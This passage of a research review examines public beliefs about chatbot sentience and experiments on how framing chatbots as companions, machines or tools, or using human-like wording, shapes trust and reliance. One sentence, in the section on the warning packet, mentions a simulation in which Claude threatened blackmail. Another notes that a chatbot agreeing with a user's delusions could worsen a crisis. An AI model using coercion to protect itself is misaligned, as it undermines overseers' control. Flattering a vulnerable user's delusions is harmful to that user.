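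The choice of sample matters too. In late 2024 the Sentience Institute put its questions to a nationally representative sample and to 1,510 people from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that 17% of the representative sample said sentient AIs already existed and 38% were not sure. On Prolific, 11% said yes and 25% were not sure. Colombatto and colleagues also recruited through Prolific, so the fairest comparison with their 57% is the 36% of Prolific users who did not answer "no". The remaining gap is probably due largely to their scale, on which any answer but the lowest counts as some belief in consciousness.

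People also differ in how literally they mean it when they say a machine has a mind. Shevlin distinguishes unironic claims of this kind from ironic ones, which are like a reader's talk about what a character in a novel wants. Lemoine's claim was unironic, since he risked his job for it. It is hard to tell from a survey whether someone who says her chatbot understands her would still say so after thinking it over.

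### Heavy coverage and a flat trend

News about AI has grown enormously since 2021, but the share of people who think some AI is sentient barely changed over much the same period. If the news made people think so, that share should have risen. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) studied 5,846 articles from widely read English-language news sites and found that attention to AI rose tenfold in the six months after ChatGPT's launch. According to the Pew Research Center (2026), the share of US adults who had heard "a lot" about AI rose from 26% in December 2022 to 48% in February 2026. The wording changed slightly in 2026, but the figure had already reached 47% under the old wording. The share who thought some AI was sentient was still 17% months after reports of bots posting about consciousness on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

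This is fairly good evidence against a large effect of coverage in general, but it can't rule out a small one. If coverage had persuaded one in ten of the people who newly heard a lot about AI, that would be about two percentage points of the population, which surveys of this size could easily miss. The Sentience Institute also ran its first survey six months before the LaMDA story and its second in April to June 2023, so a belief that rose in June 2022 and faded by Christmas would not have shown up.

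Americans were more likely in 2023 than in 2021 to see AI as having emotions and feelings, but by 2026 the ratings had fallen back to their 2021 level. The rise is consistent with priming by the coverage, but also with the novelty of using ChatGPT, which arrived at the same time, and the surveys can't separate the two. Familiarity could explain the fall, as could chatbots' trained denials that they are conscious.

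In the Sentience Institute's data, people who more often read or watched stories, news and other material about AI tended to attribute more mind to it. Self-selection could explain this, as it could for science fiction fans.

Americans' attitudes towards sentient AI changed more than their belief that it exists. They were significantly more worried about AI in 2026 than in 2021, and the share who agreed that sentient AIs should be treated with respect fell from 75% to 64%. Janet Pauketat, who led the survey project, thinks people are reacting against the idea of giving sentient AIs moral standing "as if they were already here".

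### Does believing in a chatbot's feelings make people trust it?

In July and August 2024, Colombatto and colleagues tested whether people who think a chatbot is conscious trust it too much. They studied 410 US adults, after excluding 90 others, mostly for failing attention checks. Each participant answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, the participant saw a choice attributed to ChatGPT and could switch. These choices actually came from people who had taken the quiz earlier, which let the researchers control the advice.

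Participants also rated ChatGPT, either before or after the quiz, on consciousness and on twenty particular mental states. Ten of these, such as memory, planning and reasoning, measured intelligence, and the other ten, such as happiness, fear and guilt, measured experience. The average was 59 out of 100 for the intelligence items and 12 for the experience items, so participants tended to think ChatGPT was clever but felt very little.

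The advice disagreed with participants' first answers on 39% of questions, and participants switched on 58% of those. Their accuracy barely changed, from 62.7% before seeing the advice to 63.1% after, because the advice was right only about 62% of the time.

Participants who thought ChatGPT was more intelligent took more of its advice. For every ten points higher they rated its intelligence, they accepted about three percentage points more of the advice that contradicted them. Participants who rated it higher for experience accepted less, though this link was weaker. The researchers found strong evidence against the expected positive link between the single consciousness rating and taking advice, with a correlation close to zero (−0.10).

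People who rated ChatGPT as more conscious said they trusted its advice more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they did not follow it more often. A survey that asked only about trust would have supported the worry about overreliance, which the participants' choices did not support.

Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people see an emotional machine as volatile or biased. This fits Dreksler and colleagues' finding that 59% of the public thought AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without. But these links are only correlations. A stronger test is possible because researchers can shift such ratings by random assignment, as a Princeton team did by presenting chatbots as machines, tools or companions.

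The quiz was also about population figures, such as how Colombia compares with Germany, and a sympathetic adviser is no help with those. Someone asking whether to leave a husband or stop taking an antidepressant might well prefer an adviser who seems to care. Colombatto and colleagues raise this possibility, but their experiment can't test it. The possibility matters because the people most likely to see ChatGPT as conscious were frequent users of companion apps such as Replika, while how often people used ordinary chatbots made no detectable difference. In May 2026, *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) reported that 27% of 4,031 US adults surveyed online used AI for emotional or social purposes.

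### When the belief is tied to harm

Lemoine's own case is one of the best documented. He acted on his belief by circulating a confidential memo, seeking a lawyer for LaMDA and going to the press. Google said it fired him for the disclosures, so his belief led to his dismissal only through his actions.

Much more serious incidents have followed. Shevlin writes that relationships with AI companions have been implicated in cases of psychosis, suicide and attempted murder, and that the user's belief in a conscious or minded partner often "exacerbated or triggered" them. In that passage he doesn't count the cases or separate those in which the belief made an existing crisis worse from those in which it started one. The distinction matters because psychosis can itself produce the conviction that a machine is alive or has chosen someone for a special purpose. In such cases the belief is a symptom,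 though a chatbot that agrees with it could still make things worse.

It is reasonably well established that some users came to serious harm during intense relationships with chatbots. In most accounts, though, the claim that believing the chatbot was conscious caused the harm is an inference from the order of events or from what the user wrote. The survey figures also count against treating the belief as dangerous in itself. If about a third of chatbot users have at some point thought theirs was conscious, nearly all of them did so without catastrophic harm. The television producer Rob Burley, whom Shevlin cites, described in *The Times* an intense friendship with "Tom", an instance of Claude that claimed to be sentient. Most such attachments probably resemble his more than the cases that end in a death.

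Some risks don't depend on believing that chatbots are sentient. Five months before the *Post* article, Google researchers warned in a paper on LaMDA that people might share personal thoughts with chatbots that imitate humans, even when they know the chatbots aren't human. Someone who is certain that a chatbot feels nothing can still tell it about a suicidal plan and get a bad answer.

Caviola (2025), in *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI*, argues that a society that wrongly believed its AIs were sentient might waste resources on their welfare or resist safety measures as cruel, while one that wrongly denied it might cause suffering on an enormous scale. These are forecasts about whole societies. For individual users, the most useful evidence would be when the belief, the illness and the heavy use each began. Chat logs could often provide those dates, if families and companies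 were willing to share the logs with researchers.

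## A Princeton experiment that presented chatbots as machines, tools or companions

Hardly any of the people who read about LaMDA could try it. Today people usually encounter a chatbot and a description of it at about the same time. Someone might see an advertisement or hear a colleague's warning and open the app that evening. These descriptions vary: Replika's website advertises a companion "who cares", while a *New York Times* reporter called AI language models "prediction machines". Researchers can study their effect by giving randomly chosen groups different descriptions of a chatbot, then asking everyone the same questions. A team led from Princeton did this in two studies with a total of 1,074 participants, following a smaller experiment at MIT.

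### One chatbot, three descriptions

Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, recruited 310 people to try a chatbot that offered mental health support and decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. The researchers told a third of them that it was an ordinary text-completion program with no motives. They told another third that it had learned empathy in training, and the rest that it was manipulative and would be nice only to sell them a service, according to Scientific American's *The Assumptions You Bring into Conversation with an AI Bot*. Regardless of the description, about half of each group talked to a chatbot built on GPT-3, an early LLM from OpenAI, and the others talked to a version of ELIZA.

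Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT modelled ELIZA's psychotherapist on the approach of Carl Rogers, who reflected patients' statements back to them and gave no advice. The program looks for keywords and turns the user's words into a question or a prompt, so a remark about someone's mother may produce a request to hear more about the family. *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* recounts that users nevertheless credited it with human qualities, a tendency researchers still call the "ELIZA effect".

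In the MIT experiment, the descriptions clearly affected people who used GPT-3 but had no detectable effect on the ratings people gave ELIZA.

| Rating from 1 to 7 | Told it was caring | Told it had no motives | Told it was manipulative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 is trustworthy | 5.13 | 4.59 | 3.81 |
| GPT-3 is empathetic | 5.24 | 4.15 | 3.88 |
| GPT-3 gave effective advice | 4.52 | 3.65 | 3.58 |
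| ELIZA is trustworthy | 1.83 | 1.88 | 2.02 |
| ELIZA is empathetic | 1.96 | 1.49 | 1.62 |

*Averages from the study's supplementary tables.*

In every group, ELIZA's users strongly agreed (more than 6 out of 7) that it often said things that made no sense. A description seems to influence how people judge a fluent reply, but not to make a bad reply seem good. The people in this study may have been much harder to impress than the 1960s users who gave the ELIZA effect its name because those earlier users had no better program to compare it with.

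Among the GPT-3 users, the flattering description also had a larger effect than the warning. People who heard that the chatbot was manipulative trusted it less, but rated its empathy and advice about the same as people who heard that it had no motives.

Press accounts disagree about how many people believed what they had heard. MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* reports that 88% of people who heard the caring description believed it, compared with 79% for the neutral one and 44% for the manipulative one. Axios' *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI* (2023) gives 24% for the manipulative one, and Scientific American reported that most people in all three groups had the experience they had been led to expect.

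The supplementary tables to *Influencing human–AI interaction* largely settle this. They don't list how many people saw each motive in the chatbot, but the counts can be worked out from the averages, because each average is a total divided by a whole number of people and only one set of counts fits them all. Sixteen of the 160 GPT-3 users and 17 of the 150 ELIZA users thought their chatbot manipulative. Even if all 33 were among the 99 people the researchers had warned, at most a third of those 99 believed the warning, which rules out 44% and is consistent with 24%. The 88% figure can only describe GPT-3 users, because just 15 ELIZA users thought their chatbot caring.

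By the same arithmetic, 78 GPT-3 users thought the chatbot was caring, although only 54 had been told so. At least 24 people therefore reached that view without being told. In The Tech's *Silicon Souls*, Liu confirmed that many people who had been warned that the chatbot was manipulative later answered "caring" or "no motive". Their scepticism was reasonable, since the researchers had made up the manipulative motive.

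The experiment's best-known claim is that beliefs about a chatbot can be self-fulfilling, because people who think it caring write more warmly and get warmer replies, while the opposite happens to people who think it manipulative. The evidence for this loop is weaker than the evidence on trust. When the researchers tracked the tone of the conversations, they grouped participants by the motive each saw in the chatbot at the end, not by the description each was randomly assigned. The downward trend in tone comes from the 16 GPT-3 users who thought the chatbot manipulative, and some of them may have thought so because the conversation had gone badly. Among users who thought it caring, the chatbot's messages became slightly more positive by one of two measures, but the users' own messages did not. The loop is plausible, because an LLM continues whatever text it receives, but this analysis can't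 establish it.

### Three videos about the same technology

Pataranutaporn's team described one unfamiliar chatbot, whereas Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, described LLMs in general and named ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as examples. In November 2024 they recruited 470 US adults through Prolific, excluding anyone who had studied or worked in computer science or claimed more than basic knowledge of AI. Participants watched one of three videos, or none, then rated how far current LLMs possess each of 40 mental capacities, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (highly).

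The videos have the same narrator and introduction and last under five minutes. In the machine video, the narrator explains that an LLM builds its answers by predicting one word after another. Using the sentence "My favorite summer activity is going to the...", she shows why "beach" is a likely ending and how a little randomness might produce "mountains" instead. The tool video covers uses, such as summarising a text, and offers tips, such as being specific in a request. In the companion video, the narrator compares talking to an LLM to talking to "a close friend who truly cares about you". This video shows the LLM as a robot, rather than the labelled box used in the other two, and ends by calling LLMs "social and intelligent beings".

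Chen's team based the three videos on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that people can explain a complicated system in different ways. For example, an engineer can explain a chess computer's move by the electrical state of its circuits (the physical stance) or by what its programmers built it to do (the design stance). An opponent will more likely think that the computer wants to protect its queen (the intentional stance). The companion video invites viewers to think about LLMs the way the opponent thinks about the computer.

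| Rating from 1 to 7 | Companion video | Other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 capacities | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive capacities | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional capacities | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Bodily capacities | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| How human-like LLMs are | 2.62 | 2.15 |

*Average ratings in the first study by Chen and colleagues.*

The five-minute companion video, which told viewers that an LLM is like a caring friend, raised the average rating by about a third of a point. It raised both the cognitive ratings, which include remembering and reasoning, and the emotional ratings by half a point. The "emotional" label is loose because the researchers grouped capacities whose ratings rose and fell together, and this group included "having free will" and "having intentions". Even after the video, people rated these capacities close to the bottom of the scale.

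Chen's team checked whether viewers were only repeating what the narrator told them. The difference remained when the team excluded the five capacities that the companion video mentions, so viewers had also drawn their own conclusions about the other capacities.

Some of the higher cognitive ratings may be fair, since chatbots carry out computations. The higher emotional ratings are harder to defend, because there is no good evidence that LLMs have feelings or free will.

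People who watched the machine or tool videos rated the mental capacities of LLMs about the same as people who watched no video. Tool and machine viewers both felt more confident that they could get an LLM to do what they wanted (5.39 and 5.15, against 4.70 without a video). Machine viewers, who had learned that chatbots predict words, also had warmer feelings about LLMs than people who saw no video (4.98 against 4.48).

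Tool viewers also trusted LLMs' results more than companion viewers did (4.77 versus 4.31), with the other two groups in between. The companion video, which made LLMs seem most like people, therefore produced the least trust. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) offers one explanation. In its experiment with 115 people in Los Angeles, 58 talked to versions of a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to be more or less warm and more or less competent. Increasing warmth from the lowest to the highest level raised ratings of how human the chatbot seemed by 1.3 points out of 7, while competence had no clear effect. Competence mattered far more for trust, raising it by 2.3 points, compared with 0.6 for warmth. The companion video is mostly about warmth and the tool video mostly about competence, so the trust gap is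 what we would expect from Kadambi's results. However, Kadambi's team changed how a chatbot behaved, while Chen's team changed only what people heard about it.

### When the chatbot contradicts itself

In August 2025, nine months after the first study, Chen's team repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and added a test of behaviour. Each participant answered eight trivia questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to travel from the mouth to the stomach. They could see an answer and an explanation from Theta, an invented LLM system whose responses the researchers had prepared in advance.

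Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contained a contradiction. In one, Theta gives the correct answer of 7 seconds, but a few sentences later it gives around 30 seconds as the time food stays in the oesophagus. Every participant saw two answers of each kind: right and consistent, right and contradictory, wrong and consistent, and wrong and contradictory.

Participants gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, and the video made no significant difference. The rate was 76.6% for companion viewers, 75.8% for people who saw no video, 75.1% for machine viewers and 74.4% for tool viewers. In the first study, tool viewers had reported more trust than companion viewers, but in this one they were no more likely to accept Theta's answers.

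Participants agreed with 85% of Theta's consistent answers and 62% of its contradictory ones. The gap was wider among people who had watched the machine video, at 87% against 57%. This is the only sign in either study that a video changed what people did. Their overall rate of agreement stayed roughly the same, because they accepted slightly more of the consistent answers and fewer of the contradictory ones.

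Rejecting Theta's contradictory answers did not, on average, bring participants closer to the truth, because those answers were just as likely to be right as consistent ones. Across all groups, participants got 45% of the questions right whether or not Theta had contradicted itself. They did worse than guessing because the researchers had chosen questions outside common knowledge and many people seem to have started with the wrong idea. Participants accepted about 80% of Theta's wrong answers and rejected about 29% of its right ones. In everyday use, a contradiction is probably a warning sign, and someone who notices one may check the answer, but Chen's participants could only choose between the two answers.

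The machine video also did not help people reject wrong answers that were internally consistent. People who watched it accepted 87% of the consistent answers, and half of those were false.

The companion video's effect on beliefs replicated in the new sample. Participants in 2025 rated LLMs' cognitive capacities somewhat lower than participants in 2024 had (5.22 against 5.58 on the five capacities both studies measured), but rated their emotional capacities about the same. Growing familiarity with LLMs could explain the drop, but so could a change in screening. In 2025 the researchers asked people how often they used LLMs instead of how much they knew about AI, which may have produced a different kind of sample.

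Half of the participants rated LLMs before the quiz and half afterwards. Among those who watched the companion video, people who had already worked with Theta gave lower cognitive ratings than those who had not (5.41 against 5.83), and tool viewers showed a similar difference. This is what we would expect if the videos acted as primes. But the pattern appeared only when the researchers analyzed the videos separately, and Theta was an unusually poor assistant. Working with a better one might have confirmed the video's message.

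The companion video changed beliefs but had no detectable effect on reliance, possibly because the two were only weakly linked. People who rated LLMs higher on cognitive capacities agreed with Theta more often, while the emotional ratings made no detectable difference. Colombatto's team had found much the same with ChatGPT and population figures. Even if the link with cognitive ratings were causal, a half-point rise in those ratings would have increased agreement by only about one and a half percentage points, too little for a study of this size to detect. The result therefore doesn't rule out an effect of such messages on reliance, but it suggests that the effect of one short video, on trivia questions, is small.

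### A companion with or without a mind

Trivia questions are an odd way to test the effects of a video about friendship. Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, studied companionship directly. They approached people at community fairs, shopping venues, campus centres and a museum, and invited them to chat for 15 minutes with Jackie, a companion they had created on Replika. Beforehand, each person read one of two nearly identical descriptions. One described Jackie as computing replies from a database and simulating a social role "without any mind or emotion behind it", while the other described Jackie as thinking, reflecting and offering real connection based on "their deep mind and emotion".

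Afterwards, participants rated Jackie's potential as a companion on two scales. The first measured the feeling of being in step with someone who is present and cares. People who had read the minded description averaged about 3.0 out of 7, against about 2.1 for the others. Banks and Li report a difference of 0.42 points, but their other statistics are consistent only if that is each group's distance from the overall average, which makes the gap between the groups about 0.8. The second scale measured whether the exchange could leave people feeling inspired or fulfilled, and the groups did not differ significantly on it. Most participants were sceptical of Jackie whichever description they had read.

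This experiment, published in October 2026, is the most recent of its kind, but it had only 46 participants, 23 in each group, so a few unusual people could produce or hide a difference. It is also unclear how far the descriptions worked as intended. By the end, 12 of the 23 people who had read the minded description chose "warm, empathetic entity" to describe Jackie, at least in part, compared with 6 of the other 23, and that difference could be chance. People's prior beliefs about AI minds were much more closely tied to their ratings than the description was, though the links with prior beliefs are only correlations.

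Banks and Li question laws that require chatbots to remind users that they aren't talking to a human, because the reminders might take a real benefit away from people who find support in a companion. They may be right, but this experiment is weak evidence for that worry. It had no group without a description, so it is unclear whether the mindless wording lowered the ratings or the minded wording raised them.

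### How far the results reach

All of these experiments measured people within about an hour of the message. Chen's second study repeated the first on different people, which shows that the effect can be reproduced but not that it lasts. The film *Robot and Frank* still influenced viewers' picture of a care robot 16 days later, but nobody has checked whether a five-minute video about LLMs has an effect that lasts as long. People also hear many messages in a month, some of them contradictory, and these studies can't predict which would influence them most.

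Repeated use may matter more than any description. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, 52 people talked to a chatbot as if to a friend for five days in a row. Afterward, they thought chatbots were considerably more empathetic than they did after a period of journaling, but their trust in chatbots was no higher.

Chen's participants were not typical Americans either. More than nine in ten had at least a bachelor's degree, and about two-thirds were women. The second study excluded anyone who used LLMs more than twice a week. This made sense because the researchers wanted people whose views were not yet fixed, but it makes the results least informative about the people who now use chatbots most, who have a lot of experience to weigh against a five-minute video.

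Participants may also have worked out what the researchers wanted. Chen's instructions made this easier, because video viewers had to list one or two things they had learned and then immediately rate LLMs based on their prior experience and what they had "just learned in the video". The ratings therefore partly measure whether people understood the video. Some results are hard to explain as politeness, though. Participants trying to please the researchers would have lowered their ratings after the machine video, and machine viewers didn't. In the MIT study, such participants would have called the chatbot manipulative after being warned that it was, and most people didn't. Machine viewers' reactions to contradictions are the hardest to fake, since few of them could have guessed that the researchers were counting contradictions.

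That result has a different weakness. In the first study, people who watched the machine video also took a short quiz on how LLMs work, with questions about attention and word prediction that the other groups did not get. If the second study kept the quiz along with the rest of the video procedure, the quiz may have led machine viewers to read carefully. The researchers didn't test why the video had its effect.

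It is also unclear which part of the companion video caused its effect, because the video differs from the others in its claims, vocabulary and drawing of a robot. Wording alone may not be enough, since a New York University team that changed only the human-like language in articles about AI found no effect on readers' beliefs.

### What this suggests for explaining chatbots

Schools, newspapers and chatbot companies have to explain these systems to people in a few minutes, and the machine video is a decent starting point. Its viewers were more confident about using LLMs and liked them more than people who saw no video, and they were better at noticing when an answer contradicted itself. This is some reassurance for anyone who fears that a frank explanation will scare the public away from a useful technology.

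The video explanation did not make people attribute less of a mind to LLMs than they would have without it. Their ratings of LLMs' emotions were already close to the minimum, so a video like this might have more effect on people who believe that their chatbot loves them, but Chen's team didn't study that group.

The script would also need updating. The narrator says that LLMs "simply" predict the next word, which is true of the basic mechanism but leaves out the further training that shapes a chatbot's answers and the tools many chatbots now use, such as web search. A viewer could conclude that a chatbot can't do anything difficult, and neither study included a question about which tasks people thought LLMs could do.

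The most important gap concerns answers that are wrong but well written. Knowing that a system predicts words gives readers some reason to distrust an explanation that contradicts itself, but it doesn't help them spot a smooth, consistent one that is entirely false. Pattie Maes, the senior researcher on the MIT study, told Axios that people should describe these systems as "not completely correct or accurate", so that users make up their own minds. Her advice would be easy to test with Chen's materials. Researchers could add a minute to the machine video in which the narrator shows a fluent, consistent and completely wrong answer, and then count how many of Theta's consistent false answers viewers still accept. They would also have to count the right answers that viewers reject, because a warning that makes people doubt everything would make them accept fewer false answers too.

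## A New York University test of human-like wording in articles about AI

The Princeton companion video differed from the others in its claims, vocabulary and pictures. Many critics of AI coverage worry mostly about vocabulary. They think an otherwise accurate article can mislead readers by saying that a chatbot "thinks", "understands" or "hallucinates" (presents false information as fact). In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, a team led by Betty Li Hou of New York University tested this by giving people the same articles with and without such words.

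### The complaint about "thinks" and "hallucinates"

Four months after ChatGPT's launch, Undark's *ChatGPT Isn't Hallucinating, It's Bullshitting* (2023) argued that the words people use for AI affect how they use it and how they see its errors. It said that "hallucinating" misleads readers because the word suggests illness, while a chatbot that gives Mars a population of 2.5 billion is working as designed.

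Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* adds the worry that people who think of the program as an agent may stop holding its users and programmers responsible when something goes wrong. Another version of the essay, Live Science's *ChatGPT isn't 'hallucinating' — it's just churning out BS*, says that misunderstanding the technology is also bad in itself.

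In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, Emily Bender, the linguist who criticised the LaMDA claims, and Nanna Inie of the IT University of Copenhagen asked for more accurate wording in science, journalism and everyday talk. They think treating chatbots as people is especially dangerous for anyone prone to delusions. Emily Tucker, who runs a privacy centre at Georgetown Law, took a stronger position in 2022, announcing that she planned to stop using the terms "artificial intelligence", "AI" and "machine learning" because she thought they would lead the public to overestimate what the technology can do.

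Some technical terms also have two meanings. Travis LaCroix, Fintan Mallory and Sasha Luccioni call this "strategic polysemy" in a paper whose abstract appears in Language Log's *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"* (2026). For example, an engineer can use "introspection" in a narrow technical sense while the public imagines a machine examining its own thoughts and feelings.

The Canadian blogger Downes (2026) doubts that human-like wording about AI fools people. We talk the same way about pets, appliances and the weather, and someone who says her car doesn't want to start isn't claiming that it has desires. The disagreement is partly about how readers interpret such wording, which an experiment can test.

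### How human-like the coverage is

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI as We Describe It*, measured how often public discussion describes chatbots in human terms. They collected 21,773 English-language items about LLMs and health from December 2022 to December 2024, including news articles, research press releases, YouTube and TikTok videos, and Reddit posts. In each sentence that mentioned an LLM, they blanked out its name and used a language model to estimate how probable a human pronoun and a non-human pronoun were in the gap. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the human probability to the non-human one. A score of 0 means both pronouns fit equally well, and a negative score means the non-human pronoun fits better.

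On all five channels, at least three-quarters of items scored below zero, so most coverage treated chatbots as things. Scores varied most on TikTok and Reddit, where the most human-like items scored around 2 or higher and included people saying that a chatbot cared about them. Press releases and news articles scored low, though the paper is inconsistent about which scored lowest.

News From The States reported that two researchers at Iowa State University, Jo Mackiewicz and Jeanine Aune, were also surprised to find that news writing did not typically describe AI in human terms. They found that even "learns" did not always imply that AI was a person when they read the word in context.

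Neither result settles the critics' complaint. The pronoun method might score "it hallucinated the reference" as machine-like, although the critics object to that verb. The Zhou study covers only health, but it found that most items omitted an explanation of how LLMs work, which deleting "thinks" from an article would not supply. About 31% of the YouTube videos explained that an LLM generates text from probabilities, while fewer than 3% of items on each of the other channels did.

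### The same articles with different verbs

Hou's team recruited US residents without a computer science background through Prolific between January and May 2026. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading three articles totalling seven or eight pages. They also took a nine-question reading test, and the researchers kept the 815 people who got at least seven answers right.

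The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five packets. Two packets were about LLMs, and two were about recommendation systems, which companies use to suggest films or products. Within each pair, one packet used human-like language and the other used plain language. These four packets were read by 718 people, and the other 97 read a packet of warnings about AI catastrophe.

The team used real articles. For the LLM packets, they took excerpts from an explainer by the internet company Cloudflare, a feature in *MIT Technology Review* and OpenAI's announcement of its o1-preview model. They replaced verbs that suggest human abilities with neutral ones, or the reverse, and changed whether the text described the AI or its users as performing the action. For example, "the model performs a task" could become "the model is used to perform a task".

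One sentence about the models ends "nobody fully understands how they think and make the decisions they do" in the human-like version and "nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them" in the plain version. Some edits were more dramatic, such as those to the feature's account of how OpenAI researchers accidentally left a model training for days and found that it could now add. In the human-like version, models "have an epiphany, as if a lightbulb had switched on", while in the plain version their accuracy stays low and then suddenly improves.

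The plain version still contains a good deal of the language that critics dislike, including "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "neural networks", so Tucker would object to it too. The experiment therefore compares heavy with light use of human-like language. It doesn't test "hallucinate", the most criticised word, which appears in neither LLM packet.

The questions covered five topics that come up in debates about AI:

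- who is responsible when AI use causes harm
- whether humans might lose control of AI
- whether AI will replace doctors, teachers and other workers
- how much safety testing can achieve
- whether AI is good or bad for society

### What a Bayes factor of 8 means

When the researchers combined the LLM and recommendation-system packets, 12 of the 13 outcomes favoured the hypothesis that wording made no difference. They measured the strength of this evidence with Bayes factors, which divide the probability of the data under one hypothesis by the probability of the data under another. An ordinary significance test can fail to find an effect either because there isn't one or because the study was too small. A Bayes factor can distinguish evidence of no effect from a lack of evidence.

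Participants rated AI's impact on society on a five-point scale. Readers of the LLM packets became 0.13 points more positive whether the wording was human-like or plain. For recommendation systems, the changes were 0.10 with human-like wording and 0.05 with plain wording. The combined Bayes factor was 8.21 in favour of no effect, meaning the data were about eight times as probable if wording made no difference as if it made some.

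The factor measures how far the results should change a reader's mind. With a factor of 8.21, someone who previously thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now put the chance of no effect at about 89%. Someone who thought an effect four times as likely as none should now think no effect about twice as likely. By the convention Hou's team followed, factors above 3 are moderate evidence and factors above 10 are strong. The factors for the 12 outcomes ranged from 3.8 to 9.2, so all of this evidence is moderate.

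The factors also depend on how large an effect the researchers expected. They assumed that wording, if it mattered, would typically shift answers by about half a point on a five-point scale. For the LLM packets alone, the factors then favoured no effect on seven of the 13 outcomes. When the researchers assumed effects half that size, the factors favoured no effect on only two, though none gave even moderate evidence that wording mattered. The study is therefore much better evidence against a shift of half a point than against a shift of a twentieth of a point.

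The exception among the combined outcomes was the question of whether AI would match human teachers within 10 to 20 years. Agreement rose from 30% to 34% among readers of the human-like LLM packet and barely moved among readers of the plain one. With 13 outcomes, one result like this could easily be due to chance.

The results counted against the worry about blame. Participants ranked how responsible the user, the developer and the AI were in scenarios such as a restaurant chatbot giving a customer wrong allergy information. In every group, they tended to put the user first and the AI last. Human-like wording made no detectable difference to any of the three rankings, and the Bayes factors favoured no effect by between 6 and 7 to 1.

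### The packet of warnings

The warning packet contained a paper on catastrophic risks, a *New York Times* article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and an Anthropic report that its model Claude had threatened blackmail in a simulation. Its readers became 0.40 points less positive about AI's impact on society, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change. Their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 points, with a Bayes factor of 37, and their predictions about jobs hardly changed.

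The researchers included this packet to check that one reading session could change people's answers, and it clearly did. But a strong warning is a much bigger stimulus than a changed verb, so the check doesn't show that the questions would detect a small effect.

The warning may well also have left its readers more worried than the other participants. Participants saw different statements about losing control before and after reading, and the later ones were more extreme. One early statement was that AI can influence people's opinions, while a later one was that humans might no longer be able to turn advanced systems off. Agreement fell in every group, but by only 0.14 points among readers of the warnings, compared with 0.29 to 0.75 in the other four groups. Hou's team called the result inconclusive, but they looked only at the change within the warning group.

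Participants also described a picture of a chatbot conversation in their own words, and an LLM counted the human-like phrases. Hou's team reports "strong evidence" that people who read the warnings used more of these phrases afterwards, but the Bayes factor was 2.67, which is inconclusive by the paper's thresholds. Among people who read about LLMs, there was strong evidence (a Bayes factor of 18) that articles with human-like wording did not make their descriptions more human-like.

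### Does human-like wording make people trust a product?

Two years earlier, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) tested the claim that human-like descriptions lead to misplaced trust in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*. Bender, a critic of such language, was a co-author. The 954 participants compared eight pairs of invented products, such as two health apps or two legal advisers. In each pair, one randomly chosen product had a human-like description and the other a plain one, and participants chose which they would trust more.

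Participants chose the product with the human-like description 51% of the time, which is consistent with no preference. The result was the same when they were asked which product would work better for people in general.

Some products were exceptions. People preferred human-like descriptions of recommendation tools and personal assistants, and in the first of the two studies they preferred plain descriptions of drones. The preference for human-like descriptions of assistants remained when the researchers replaced verbs of thought, such as "know" and "decide", with verbs of action, such as "collect" and "choose", so it probably had more to do with the product than the type of verb.

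Forcing participants to choose between two products had drawbacks. Many said they distrusted both and had picked the less risky one. One trusted AI more with moving goods than with moving people, however the products were described. Choosing between imaginary products is also very different from deciding whether to believe a chatbot.

Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026), in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, found effects that differed from what critics would expect. In August 2025, the University of Augsburg team gave 862 people in Germany a news article about a chatbot that had answered patients' questions better than doctors. One version stressed progress and the other risk. Each version had three forms, which described the chatbot as warm and empathetic, as precise and objective, or in neither way.

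| Description of the chatbot | Risk article | Progress article |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | +0.43 |
| Warm and empathetic | +0.28 | +0.31 |
| Precise and objective | +0.48 | +0.43 |

*Trust in AI on a 7-point scale, relative to the top left cell. Worked out from the study's regression coefficients for someone with average experience of and attitudes to AI.*

The paper reports that a progress frame raised trust, but its table shows this only for articles that did not describe the chatbot's character. With either description, the progress and risk articles produced almost the same trust. Only the risk article with no description left people wary, and switching to the progress frame or adding either description made them less so.

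Machine-like wording raised trust in the risk article more reliably than human-like wording did. Silva Luna and colleagues think it reminded readers that machines are supposed to be accurate. This is a problem for the advice to describe chatbots as machines, because "precise and objective" is mechanical language but a dangerous thing to believe about an LLM. A description often misleads because of what it claims, whether its wording is human-like or machine-like.

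In a second experiment, 868 people read an article about AI and jobs and then talked to a chatbot about brain-computer interfaces. Some talked to "Kai", which had a human avatar and a warm manner, and others talked to "InfoBot", which had a chip icon and a terse manner. People felt a stronger personal connection with Kai, by about half a point on a 7-point scale, but trusted it no more than InfoBot. The Princeton companion video had not raised trust either.

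The Augsburg team had planned to exclude anyone who gave identical answers throughout more than one block of questions. That rule would have removed about three-quarters of the participants, so the team loosened it before analysing the data. Many people seem to have answered carelessly, which would make small effects harder to detect.

### Why the Princeton result can still be right

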